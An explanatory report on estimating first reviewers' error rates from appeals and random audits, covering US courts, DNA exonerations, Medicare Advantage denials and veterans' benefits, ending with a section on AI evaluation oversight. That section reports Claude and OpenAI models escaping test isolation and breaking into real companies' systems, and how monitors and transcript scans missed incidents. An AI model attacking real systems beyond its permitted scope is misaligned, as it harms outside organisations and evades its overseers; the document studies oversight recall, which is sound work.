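A later national survey gave similar figures. *Appeals of Civil Trials Concluded in 2005* (Farole and Cohen, 2011) estimates that appeal courts reversed or modified 35% of the trial results they ruled on, or 3.1% of all 26,950 trials. Trials made up only about 3% of the civil cases that courts disposed of.

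In the 2005 survey, the parties appealed 44% of trials with awards of $1 million or more, but only 10% of those with awards below $100,000. The reversal rate was also higher in large cases, at 49% for awards of $100,000 or more and 34% for smaller ones. It should have been lower if high stakes simply encouraged people to try weaker appeals. Trials over large sums may involve more difficult rulings, or expensive lawyers may find mistakes that others would miss. Appeal judges may also be more suspicious of large awards.

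### Why defendants win more appeals than plaintiffs

Eisenberg and Heise (2009), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts?*, studied 8,038 of the 2001 trials and 549 concluded appeals. Appeal courts reversed the result in 41.5% of defendants' appeals but only 21.5% of plaintiffs'. They reversed 33.7% of jury trials and 27.5% of trials that a judge decided alone. The gap between defendants and plaintiffs was almost the same in the 2005 trials, at 40.9% and 21%, according to Eisenberg and Heise (2015), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?*

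The odds of reversal were thus about 2.6 times as high for defendants as for plaintiffs. If appeal courts always ruled correctly, the odds equation would imply that either trial courts made more mistakes in favor of plaintiffs or losing defendants were better at picking which cases to appeal.

Eisenberg and Heise's 2009 analysis suggests that appeal judges' attitudes partly explain why verdicts for plaintiffs are reversed more often. Clermont and Eisenberg had already proposed this about federal courts. They argued that appeal judges believe trial courts, especially juries, favor plaintiffs, so they lean toward defendants to compensate. If so, the appeal court, as the second reviewer, would have a higher false-reversal rate for verdicts that plaintiffs won.

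*Beware of Numbers (and Unsupported Claims of Judicial Bias)* (Edwards and Elliott, 2002) rejects the federal version of this argument, objecting that the data showed who won each appeal but not what either side had argued. In the experience of Harry Edwards, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and Linda Elliott, a lawyer at the same court, defendants seldom challenge findings of fact on appeal. Plaintiffs more often have to challenge them, because they usually carry the burden of proof at trial, and appeal courts defer to the trial court's findings of fact.

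An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap without any bias. Suppose appeal courts reverse in 50% of appeals about law and 10% of appeals about facts, whoever brings them. If 80% of defendants' appeals are about law, defendants win

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If only 30% of plaintiffs' appeals are about law, plaintiffs win 22% of their appeals. Edwards and Elliott suggest testing this by reading the written arguments and opinions and recording whether each appeal depended on law or facts. They also note that the gap varied between federal courts and did not appear in their own. Clermont and Eisenberg had attributed this variation to "local culture" without defining the term.

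In both state surveys, appeal courts reversed jury trials more often than trials by a judge alone. The critics had expected the opposite, because a judge gives reasons that a lawyer can attack. This doesn't prove that the courts distrusted juries, since a jury trial has extra steps that can go wrong, such as the judge's instructions to the jurors.

Cohen's survey also gives some evidence of selection. Businesses made up 57% of the defendants who appealed, while individuals made up 79% of the plaintiffs. A company that often faces lawsuits may get better advice about which cases to appeal. About 32% of defendants' appeals ended in withdrawal or transfer to another court, compared with 18% of plaintiffs', so the parties probably settled more of the defendants' appeals. If the settled appeals were mostly weak, settlement would have raised the defendants' success rate.

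The 2015 study found some support for both explanations. Heise and Wells (2016), in *Revisiting Eisenberg and Plaintiff Success*, combined the two surveys and found no significant link between plaintiffs' success at trial and their success defending those victories on appeal. They think selection is probably one reason. Nobody in this debate has measured the share of wrong verdicts on each side, so the gap can't show whether trial courts favor plaintiffs.

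### Courts that must hear appeals and courts that choose them

Federal appeals courts outside the specialized Federal Circuit decided 24,318 cases on the merits in the year to September 30, 2025. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* gives a reversal rate of 7.9%, excluding petitions that began in the appeals courts. The rate was 11.5% for private civil cases other than prisoners' petitions and 7.5% for criminal cases. These courts decided 76% of all their cases from written arguments alone, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-10*.

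According to a footnote, "affirmed" includes appeals that the court affirmed in part and reversed in part, which can make a large difference to the reversal rate. Newman found that the court had reversed at least in part in 491 of the 2,025 decisions he examined, or 24%, but the official rate for the same court and years was only 12%. He attributed part of the gap to counting opinions instead of cases and leaving out appeals from government agencies, but he could not explain the rest. Without the 191 partial reversals, his rate falls to 15%, so the rule in the footnote would explain much of the gap if it already applied then. The 491 decisions were about 1% of the 38,681 cases that the trial courts had closed.

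A single unusual court can distort the national reversal rate. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed 153 of 176 criminal cases (86.9%) in fiscal 2025, up from four of 40 (10%) two years earlier, according to the 2023 edition of *Table B-5*. The tables don't list reasons for reversals, but trials are unlikely to have become that much worse in two years. A more plausible cause is something that affected many cases at once, such as a Supreme Court ruling or a pardon. Without that court, the national rate for criminal cases falls from 7.5% to 5.4%.

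The US Supreme Court has a much higher reversal rate because it chooses nearly all its cases. Four of the nine justices must vote to hear a case. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* reports that the Court reversed 47 of 63 decisions (74.6%) in the term that began in October 2024, close to its average of 71.4% since 2007. The Texas Supreme Court also chooses most of its cases, and Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics* reports that it reversed 75.8% of those it heard in 2025–26. A justice of California's highest court told a researcher that the court doesn't take a case "unless either the result is wrong or the language is so bad" that the opinion should not remain on the books.

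A random sample of federal appeals decisions would probably have a far lower reversal rate than the cases the Supreme Court reviews. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) counts ten reversals in 13 cases (77%) from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. But the Fifth Circuit decides about 3,100 cases a year on the merits, so the ten reversals are about 0.3% of a year's decisions.

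Rankings of courts by these rates also depend on how cases are counted. SCOTUSblog counts four cases from the Ninth Circuit in that term, all reversals, which gives a reversal rate of 100%. Ballotpedia counts five reversals and four affirmances, which gives 56%.

Changes in procedure also complicate comparisons over time. *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reports that the justices found fault with appeals courts' rulings less often in the term that ended in summer 2026 than in other recent terms. Yet by June they had reversed eight decisions summarily, without full written arguments or a hearing, compared with two in the previous term and none in the one before. Vladeck, in *The Term of the Summary Reversal*, sees this as a change in how the justices understand their role. A reversal rate based only on argued cases would leave out these summary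 reversals.

### Larger panels reverse more often

The reversal rate can also depend on how many people conduct the second review. *Trial and Error* (Halberstam, 2015) examined more than 20,000 decisions by state supreme courts from 1995 to 1998. Courts with five judges reversed 28% of the decisions they reviewed. The rate was three to four percentage points higher with seven judges, and another nine to ten points higher with nine. Like the US Supreme Court, these courts usually choose their cases, but on average they reversed fewer than half, so choosing cases doesn't always lead to a reversal rate as high as the Supreme Court's.

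States with larger courts may differ in other ways, and only five states had nine-judge courts. Halberstam therefore compared about 5,000 decisions by panels of different sizes within the same courts. Each extra judge raised the chance of reversal by about two percentage points. He found only marginal support for the possibility that larger courts were better at finding bad decisions to review.

He concludes that larger panels make worse decisions. Let e be the share of reviewed decisions that were wrong, and p the chance that the panel rules correctly on any case. Then the reversal rate is

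r = e·p + (1 − e)(1 − p).

If panels are right more often than not and reverse fewer than half of the decisions they review, then e, the share of those decisions that were wrong, must be below one half. Since right decisions outnumber wrong ones, a drop in panel accuracy adds more mistaken reversals than it removes correct ones, so the reversal rate rises. With e = 25%, a panel that is right 94% of the time reverses 28% of decisions, and one that is right 86% of the time reverses 32%.

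But this model assumes that panels are equally accurate on right and wrong decisions. The correction formula used earlier allows recall and the false-reversal rate to differ. If e is again 25%, a panel with 70% recall and a 14% false-reversal rate also reverses 28% of decisions. Raising only its recall to 86% makes the panel more accurate and increases the reversal rate to 32%. Larger panels may therefore make more mistakes or find more errors, and we can't tell which from the reversal rate alone. In either case, an operator who adds people to the second review partway through an audit should expect the measured rate to change even if the first reviewer doesn't.

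### Appeals by people later proved innocent

The standard of review can greatly reduce reversals in criminal appeals. Davies (1982), in *Affirmed*, found that a California appeal court reversed a conviction in only about 5% of these appeals. He interviewed its judges, whose basic rules favored upholding the verdict. The harmless-error rule let convictions stand despite certain legal mistakes, and the substantial-evidence rule let them stand despite some doubts about the facts, as long as enough evidence supported the verdict.

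The judges also saw little doubt about guilt in most of their cases. They may have been right, and many of the appeals were probably weak, since convicted defendants have little to lose by appealing. But a 5% reversal rate can't confirm that most of the defendants were guilty, because the same rules would have upheld many mistaken convictions. Prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal, so appeals provide no evidence about guilty people whom juries acquit.

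DNA testing made it possible to check some of these decisions against the truth. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) traced the cases of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after they were convicted of rape or murder. Garrett found written rulings on appeals or later challenges for 133 of them and looked at what the courts had decided before the DNA results.

Courts had overturned the convictions of 18 of the 133. If we count all 133 convictions as errors, the second review had a recall of 14%. Excluding death-penalty cases, which courts examine much more closely, recall was 9% (11 of 121).

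Garrett then matched each of the 121 with a randomly chosen appeal from the same state and period that involved the same crimes but no DNA test. Courts had reversed the conviction in 12 of those appeals, or 10%. Some people in the comparison group may have been innocent too, and the groups are too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points. Still, the comparison shows no sign that courts reversed innocent people's convictions more often than other convictions. If recall is no higher than the false-reversal rate, the correction formula doesn't work, and the reversal rate can't be used to estimate how many convicts are innocent.

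The rules of review explain part of this failure. Eyewitnesses had mistakenly identified 79% of the 200 at trial. Twenty-nine of the 133 argued that the police had used suggestive methods to obtain an identification, and none won a reversal on that ground. Sixty argued that the evidence was too weak to convict, and only one succeeded. To win, they generally had to show that no rational juror could have found them guilty, even with the evidence read in the prosecution's favor. For 16% of the 133, a court found merit in a complaint but ruled the error harmless.

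Courts also called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" in 10% of the innocent people's cases, compared with 8% of the matched cases. In Larry Holdren's case, a federal appeals court ruled that false expert testimony about hairs was harmless even after an initial DNA test had excluded him.

Another seven innocent people won orders for new trials, but higher courts overturned those orders. Of the 18 whose reversals stood, new juries convicted 12 again at retrial. DNA tests cleared the other six before their retrials.

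The 14% may still be too low as an estimate for innocent convicts in general, because Garrett's sample leaves out many of the appeal courts' successes by excluding people who won an appeal and went free without a DNA test. The sample also covers only rape and murder cases where testable evidence survived.

The law also affects who gets a DNA test. *DNA laws and the pursuit of racial justice* (2026) argues that state laws that made it easier for prisoners to get tests significantly increased exonerations of wrongly convicted Black Americans. Known wrongful convictions therefore come disproportionately from places and periods in which prisoners could get a test.

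Many of these errors would have been hard to find from the trial record alone. An appeal judge who read that a victim had confidently identified the defendant had no independent way to check whether the victim was right. In 1988, the Supreme Court rejected Larry Youngblood's claim that the police had failed to preserve biological evidence properly. Twelve years later, better technology allowed the degraded samples to be tested, and the results proved that he was innocent.

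## Random checks and appeals compared in health insurance and veterans' benefits

DNA tests could check the courts only where biological evidence had survived. Two American benefit systems allow a broader comparison, because someone has reviewed a random sample of the kinds of decisions that people appeal. In both systems, the appeals suggest a far higher error rate for the first reviewer than the random sample does.

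### Four in five appeals succeed

Medicare is the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. About half of its members belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers receive a fixed sum per person and pay for that person's care. For many expensive services, a doctor must first get the insurer's approval, called prior authorization. The insurer is the first reviewer, and a wrong denial is a false rejection. Since insurers keep what they don't spend, they have a financial reason to deny too much.

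The health-policy research group KFF compiles the insurers' reports to the government. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million full or partial denials that year, 7.7% of all requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers, which decide the first appeal themselves, overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials at least in part.

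If the insurers ruled correctly on all of the roughly 470,000 appeals, the bounds for challenged decisions show only that between 9.3% and 97.8% of denials were wrong.

### A random sample of one week's denials

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had already narrowed that range for an earlier year, using 247 case files. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) describes the audit. The office chose 15 of the largest insurers, which covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members, and asked each to list every denial it had issued from June 1 to June 7, 2019.

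The lists contained 12,452 prior-authorization denials, and the office drew 250 at random from three strata. To spare the insurers with the most denials some paperwork, it sampled them lightly. It took 50 of 5,177 denials from the top two insurers and 120 of 2,514 from the bottom nine, and weighted the results to match. Three of the 250 proved ineligible. The review then went as follows:

1. An expert in medical billing codes checked whether the request met the rule the insurer had cited. If the answer depended on medical need, the file went to a physician.
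2. If the physician thought the service unnecessary, the denial counted as correct.
3. If the physician thought it necessary, or wanted a second opinion, three physicians discussed the case and had to agree that it was necessary.
4. A coding expert then confirmed that the request also met Medicare's coverage rules.

The audit estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met the rules, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. One insurer had refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, although Medicare's rule for walkers has no such limit. Another insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier treatment that were already in the file.

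Steps 3 and 4 confirmed each reversal, which reduced false reversals. Step 2 had no similar safeguard, so the audit probably missed some wrong denials. If it caught 80% of wrong denials, the true rate would be 16.6%. The coding experts also knew the insurer's reasons when they judged each case, which may have inclined them to agree with the insurer.

The 13.3% also depends on what counts as wrong. One insurer denied a CT scan because the patient had not had an X-ray first. Medicare's rule doesn't require any other test first, but officials told the inspector general that insurers may add evidence-based criteria that don't contradict Medicare's. The inspector general's office could not tell whether the government would consider such denials improper, but counted them as wrong because traditional Medicare would probably have paid.

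### Can selection explain the gap?

For selection alone to explain the gap between 80.7% and 13.3%, people would need to appeal

(0.115 × 0.807) / 0.133 = 70%

of the wrong denials, and only

(0.115 × 0.193) / 0.867 = 2.6%

of the right ones. At the low end of the audit's interval, where 8.9% of denials are wrong, they would have to appeal 104% of the wrong ones, which is impossible. At the high end, 48% would be enough.

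The audit provides a direct check on the 70%. Of all denials, 2.8% were both wrong and reversed within three months, which is 21% of the wrong ones. Most of these reversals followed an appeal, and the insurers had reversed every appealed wrong denial in the sample. So only about a fifth of wrong denials were appealed in that time. Some appeals may have come later, but probably not enough to raise the share to 70%.

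Some of the difference could come from comparing 2019 with 2024. According to KFF, a smaller share of denials was appealed in 2019 (7.5%), though insurers already overturned more than 80% of the denials that were appealed. The table combines these figures with the audit's, using an overturn rate of 80% and treating all reversals of wrong denials as resulting from appeals.

| Per 1,000 denials in 2019 | Wrong, by the audit's standard | Right, by the audit's standard | Total |
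|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| Overturned | 28 | 32 | 60 |

People appealed 21% of the wrong denials and 5.4% of the right ones, so a wrong denial was about four times as likely to lead to an appeal. If insurers had overturned only the wrong denials, 28 of 75 appeals, or 37%, would have succeeded. Only 13% of all denials were wrong, so people's choice of which denials to appeal explains the increase from 13% to 37%. Something else explains the increase from 37% to the actual success rate of 80%.

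The 28 is the weak point in this calculation because it comes from only a few cases. Its 95% interval runs from 14 to 57, and at 57, selection alone would produce a success rate of 76%. The table also compares one week at 15 insurers with a full year at all of them. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the table doesn't rule it out.

### Why insurers overturn denials that the audit would accept

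The 32 denials reversed in the middle column were not necessarily mistakes. Suppose a doctor requests a scan but forgets to attach the notes that justify it. The insurer denies the request, and an auditor who reads the same file agrees. On appeal, the doctor sends the notes and the insurer approves the scan. The audit would count a correct denial, the appeal statistics would count an overturned one, and both counts would be accurate. The inspector general got its records from the insurers, so for a denial that nobody appealed, it could generally see only what the insurer had seen. KFF also mentions missing documents as a possible reason that so many appeals succeed. Nobody can say how often this happens, because insurers don't have to report why they reverse a denial.

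Insurers may also apply a more generous standard on appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and if that reviewer disagrees, the decision counts against the insurer's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant the ones it gets. It would then reverse denials that the independent reviewer might have upheld.

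Partial reversals also raise the success rate. If an insurer approves 10 of 14 therapy sessions and allows two more on appeal, the case counts as overturned.

The difference in years matters less than these other differences, since the gap between the two rates was already wide in 2019. But since the audit, a federal rule that applied to coverage from 2024 has barred prior authorization from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare. A demand for an X-ray before a CT scan, which the inspector general could not classify, should now be easier to challenge. Depending on how well insurers complied, the rule could have reduced wrong denials or made appeals easier to win, and the appeal figures can't distinguish these two effects.

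### Reversals that the appeal statistics leave out

The same audit covered 183 payment requests for care that doctors and hospitals had already provided. It estimated that 18.1% of the denials were wrong (interval 11.7% to 26.8%). Insurers had reversed about 35% of these wrong denials within three months, compared with 21% of the wrong prior-authorization denials.

Insurers overturned only 0.5% of payment denials after an appeal in 2018, according to official statistics. The inspector general estimated that 10,140 of the 270,378 payment denials in the audited week, or 3.8%, were wrong and later reversed. The rates probably differ because doctors and hospitals under contract with an insurer use its own dispute process, which doesn't count as an appeal.

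Some payment errors also came in batches. One insurer's software chose the wrong tax number for a physical therapist and treated the therapist as outside its network. The insurer said the fault might have affected another 163 payment requests. The audit exposed the problem without needing any of those 163 in its sample.

### A fall from 81% to 67% that may mean nothing

For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials. This figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, and KFF calculated it differently from earlier rates. The drop from those rates therefore does not necessarily mean that insurers' first decisions improved or that insurers became stricter on appeal.

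The 2024 figure pools all appeals, so insurers that receive many appeals dominate it, while the 2025 figure weights each insurer by its number of members. Suppose two insurers have equal membership. One receives 900 appeals and overturns its denial in 90% of them, and the other receives 100 and overturns its denial in 40%. The pooled rate is 85%, but the rate weighted by membership is 65%. Kaiser Permanente resembles the second insurer. Its members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, and it overturned 40% of appealed denials in 2025, the lowest share of the six. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025, so nobody can recalculate that year's rate using the 2024 method.

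The 2025 data offer a rough test of whether independent review makes insurers more generous. Upheld denials don't automatically go to an outside reviewer in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people with low incomes, or in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in the Medicaid plans and 43% in the marketplace plans. This fits the theory, but the three markets serve different people and cover different services, and one company, UnitedHealth Group, overturned 81% of its appealed Medicaid denials without any automatic outside review.

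### Similar shares of denials behind 95% and 36%

In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General published two reports on requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 to cover further care for patients leaving the hospital. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives much lower rates for two more expensive kinds of care. According to Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations denying long term rehab care at high rates*, insurers overturned 1,406 of 3,295 appealed denials (43%) for rehabilitation hospitals and 272 of 754 (36%) for long-term care hospitals.

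The last two columns of the table apply the same bounds, on the same assumption, to each type of care.

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials overturned | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 17% to 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospital | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 13% to 82% |
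| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 13% to 77% |

The success rates differ by a factor of almost three, but insurers overturned similar shares of all denials. The initial decisions could have been equally accurate for all three types of care. Patients appealed twice as many of the denials for long-term care hospitals, and if the extra appeals were mostly weak, they alone would lower the success rate. Insurers also have more to gain by resisting appeals for this type of care. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023 and $16,000 for one in a skilled nursing facility. An insurer that fights appeals over expensive care and concedes those over cheaper care would produce the same pattern.

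The inspector general concluded from the 95% that insurers had first denied some patients care they needed, and expressed concern about the denials nobody appealed. The concern is reasonable, but the 95% can't be applied to those denials, which were 82% of the total. Doing so would imply that insurers wrongly refused about one in nine requests for skilled nursing. A random sample of the unappealed denials, reviewed as in 2019, would show about how many were wrong, but the inspector general's two new reports contain no such review.

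Appeal success rates also varied between insurers, from 14% to 86% for rehabilitation hospitals. A doctor who knows that an insurer often reverses denials on appeal has a reason to appeal more of them, which would change the success rate for that insurer.

### The Board of Veterans' Appeals checks itself

The Board of Veterans' Appeals samples its own decisions, unlike the inspector general's audit, in which outsiders judged the insurers' decisions. The Board decides about 100,000 cases a year for veterans who disagree with the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) about disability payments and other benefits. Although the Board reviews the department's decisions, it counts as the first reviewer here because the question is how often the Board itself is wrong.

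Each month, attorneys in the Board's quality office check a random sample of draft decisions before the judges issue them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this process. Curda (2023), a GAO director, reports in *VA Disability Benefits* that the attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts in fiscal 2022, all from cases under a newer appeals procedure that the department introduced in 2019. The error rate was 8.1% (6.9% to 9.4% with GAO's margin of error), so the accuracy rate was 91.9%, just below the Board's target of 92%.

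A veteran who loses at the Board can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. From fiscal 2019 to 2022, the court remanded over 80% of appealed cases at least in part, meaning it sent them back to the Board.

The quality office counts only errors it considers "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. An attorney who spots a possible error brings it to a meeting, and it counts only if the head of the office and a majority of the attorneys agree that it fits a written definition. If reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether a judge explained the decision well enough, the draft counts as accurate. This standard leaves out reasonable disagreements and many inadequate explanations, two of the categories this report uses for reversals.

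The quality office is strict in some ways. It counts mistakes in procedure and in the treatment of the veteran, even if they don't affect the outcome. The most common error under the newer procedure, 31% of the total over three years, was sending a case back to the department for more work when the law didn't allow it. That delays the case, but it isn't a denial that a veteran would take to court. The quality office and the court are therefore looking for partly different errors.

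### What a remand means

The Board objected to the 80% figure in its reply to GAO. Veterans appeal fewer than 8% of its decisions, and the court reverses only one or two dozen a year outright, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. The Board notes that outright reversals are rare partly because the court can reverse a finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong.

Curda reports that about three quarters of the recorded reasons for remands concerned "reasons or bases", meaning the Board had not adequately explained its findings. A veteran whose case goes back for this reason may get the same decision with a better explanation, so the 80% is not the share of appealing veterans whom the Board wrongly denied benefits.

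Many remands also come from agreements between the veteran's lawyer and the department's lawyers, which the court's clerk approves without a judge examining the case. The Board says that these remands often have no bearing on the quality of its decision. Court officials told GAO that such an agreement generally acknowledges a mistake of fact or law, or a need for more information. The department's lawyers have no obvious reason to admit mistakes that the Board didn't make, although they may sometimes agree to a remand to avoid the work of a full case.

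### Decisions that passed the check and came back anyway

As with the insurers, we can ask whether selection alone could explain the gap between the error rates found by random checks and on appeal. Suppose veterans appeal 8% of decisions, the court sends back 80% of those, and 8.1% of all decisions contain an error. Selection would then explain the whole gap if veterans appealed 79% of the flawed decisions and 1.7% of the sound ones. The totals alone don't rule that out. Remands make up about 6.4% of all the Board's decisions, which at first sight agrees well with an error rate of 8.1%.

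But the agreement between 6.4% and 8.1% is mostly a coincidence. If the two reviews were finding the same errors, the court would seldom send back a decision that had passed the quality check. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a study in which the court sent back nearly three quarters of the decisions that the quality office had found free of error and veterans had appealed.

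SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* adds that the quality office found defective explanations at one sixth of the rate the court did, in the same decisions. If the court was right, the office's recall for this kind of error was at most about 17%. The one-sixth figure covers a single type of error, in decisions that veterans chose to appeal, some years before 2022, so we can't divide the 8.1% by it to get an error rate of 49%.

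### A natural experiment with nearly 600,000 cases

Because the Board chose drafts at random, its program was also an experiment. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used internal records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The quality office reviewed 5–10% of the drafts. When its attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

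Reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have differed only by chance and by whatever the review changed. If the review had removed errors that mattered to veterans or to the court, the reviewed decisions would have led to fewer appeals and fewer remands. This comparison doesn't require anyone to know which decisions were right. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and their estimates were precise because there were so many cases.

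Part of the reason is that the Board's attorneys objected to fewer than one draft in ten over much of this period, as its reported accuracy rates of 91–95% imply. Even if judges had fixed all of those drafts, more than 90% of the reviewed decisions would have gone out unchanged.

Ho and colleagues think the review failed "likely by design". The program was meant both to correct errors and to measure accuracy, and the Board published the accuracy rate as evidence of its performance. Each error the attorneys reported helped a veteran but lowered the rate. SIEPR explains that the accuracy rate and the number of cases decided affect the Board's funding. David Ames, one of the researchers and a former head of the quality office, said its best attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been reducing errors. His former job gave him unusual knowledge of the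 program, but also a personal interest in the dispute. The department's general counsel had questioned the accuracy rate as early as 2010, because so many cases were coming back from the court.

The internal records support this explanation, but the experiment alone can't establish a motive. An office that sincerely wanted to respect judges' independence might have adopted the same strict definition of an error and gotten the same result.

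GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reports that the Board also narrowed its definition of error after criticism from GAO, and stopped counting errors that could not lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. This sensibly kept trivial slips out of the accuracy rate. It also means the rate was supposed to measure the kind of error for which the court sends cases back, which makes the three-quarters figure harder to excuse.

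### Nobody checked the checkers

Curda found further problems with the accuracy rate. One official calculated it, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined, and the substitute records it put together did not reproduce the published rates. It also gave GAO two lists of errors that did not match. For fiscal 2020, one list had 208 errors and the other had 199.

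The Board didn't track whether judges corrected the errors in their drafts, and judges were free to ignore the quality office's advice. So 8.1% is the error rate in drafts, and the rate in the decisions veterans received could be lower, even by the Board's own standard. GAO recommended that the Board track corrections and study the causes of remands. GAO later reported that the Board was developing monthly reports to show judges which of their decisions the court had sent back.

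An operator of an AI system could easily build the same kind of program. If the team responsible for the first reviewer also audits it, reports the results to management and counts only errors that no colleague would dispute, the reported error rate will be too low even if the sample is random. Outside auditors have incentives too, and an inspector general may get more attention for finding problems than for finding none. The Medicare audit partly guarded against this by requiring three physicians to agree.

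Reading all 23,529 decisions issued under the newer procedure in fiscal 2022 would have eliminated the Board's margin of error, but its attorneys would still have passed every weak explanation they considered debatable.

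## Second reviews of AI oversight in practice

In 2026, Anthropic searched nearly all of its own records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It published the results in stages, correcting earlier results in later ones.

### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but some of the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular,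 the firm that built the test environments.

The review covered 141,006 runs and identified three incidents within a day. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. One run of Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real machines installed. An internal research model broke into another company's web application. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

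The first reviewer is hard to identify. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but its automated reviews generally covered only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Many of the 141,006 runs therefore had no first decision that could be right or wrong.

The July figures show that Claude attacked real systems at least six times and that existing oversight had not caught the attacks. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is neither a first reviewer's miss rate nor a good estimate of how often Claude attacks real systems when it can. Anthropic counted runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. If only 1,000 of them had a working connection, the rate among those would be 0.6%, about 140 times as high.

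### A fourth incident, outside the search

In September, Anthropic reported that the July search had missed some transcripts. To publish quickly, it had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant material. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents.

The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. After looking for other ways to reach the target, it broke into someone else's machine. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

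The July search found three of the four incidents now known. The fourth was not in the 141,006 transcripts searched, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. An audit similarly can't select an approval that is missing from the log. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A search that misses an incident also delays the report.

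Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training runs and logs from agents working under other agents. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

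### What four out of four proves

The scan's recall on known incidents was 100%, but four cases are weak evidence. If the scan finds each incident with probability s, independently of the others, it finds all four with probability s⁴. Setting

s⁴ = 0.05

gives s = 0.47. A scan that misses 53% of incidents would still pass this test one time in 20, so the 95% lower bound on recall is only about 47%. To support a claim of 90% recall, the scan would have to find 29 known incidents out of 29. Counting the seven bad runs separately would raise the bound to 65%, but four of those runs attacked the same company, so they are not independent tests.

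The lack of new incidents is also evidence that few remain undiscovered. If three more existed and were as easy to find as the four known ones, there would be 35 ways to choose four incidents from the seven, so a scan that found four would have only a 1-in-35 chance of finding exactly the four Anthropic already knew about. The chance would be 1 in 15 with two more incidents and 1 in 5 with one more. By this capture-recapture reasoning, more than two undiscovered incidents would be surprising.

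Both calculations assume that unknown incidents resemble the known ones, which may not be true. Anthropic designed the scan after it knew about all four incidents. In each of them, a model had unexpectedly reached the internet, and the first stage of the scan looked for that. If a model damaged one of Anthropic's internal systems, its transcript might contain no web address, and Claude would then never have reviewed that transcript.

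The known incidents also came from environments built by a single partner, Irregular, while the scan covered many other kinds of work. Recall could be close to 100% for Irregular's tests and much lower elsewhere. Because the July search also used AI, the known incidents may be ones that are unusually easy for AI reviewers to recognize.

Serious incidents are so rare that a random sample of the 472 million transcripts the first stage set aside would not be a practical way to estimate how many it missed. By the rule of three, to show that fewer than 100 incidents remained, someone would have to read about 14 million of those transcripts and find no incidents. It would be more practical for a team that did not know how the scan worked to write 29 or more transcripts of varied incidents, including some without internet access, and mix them in with the real ones.

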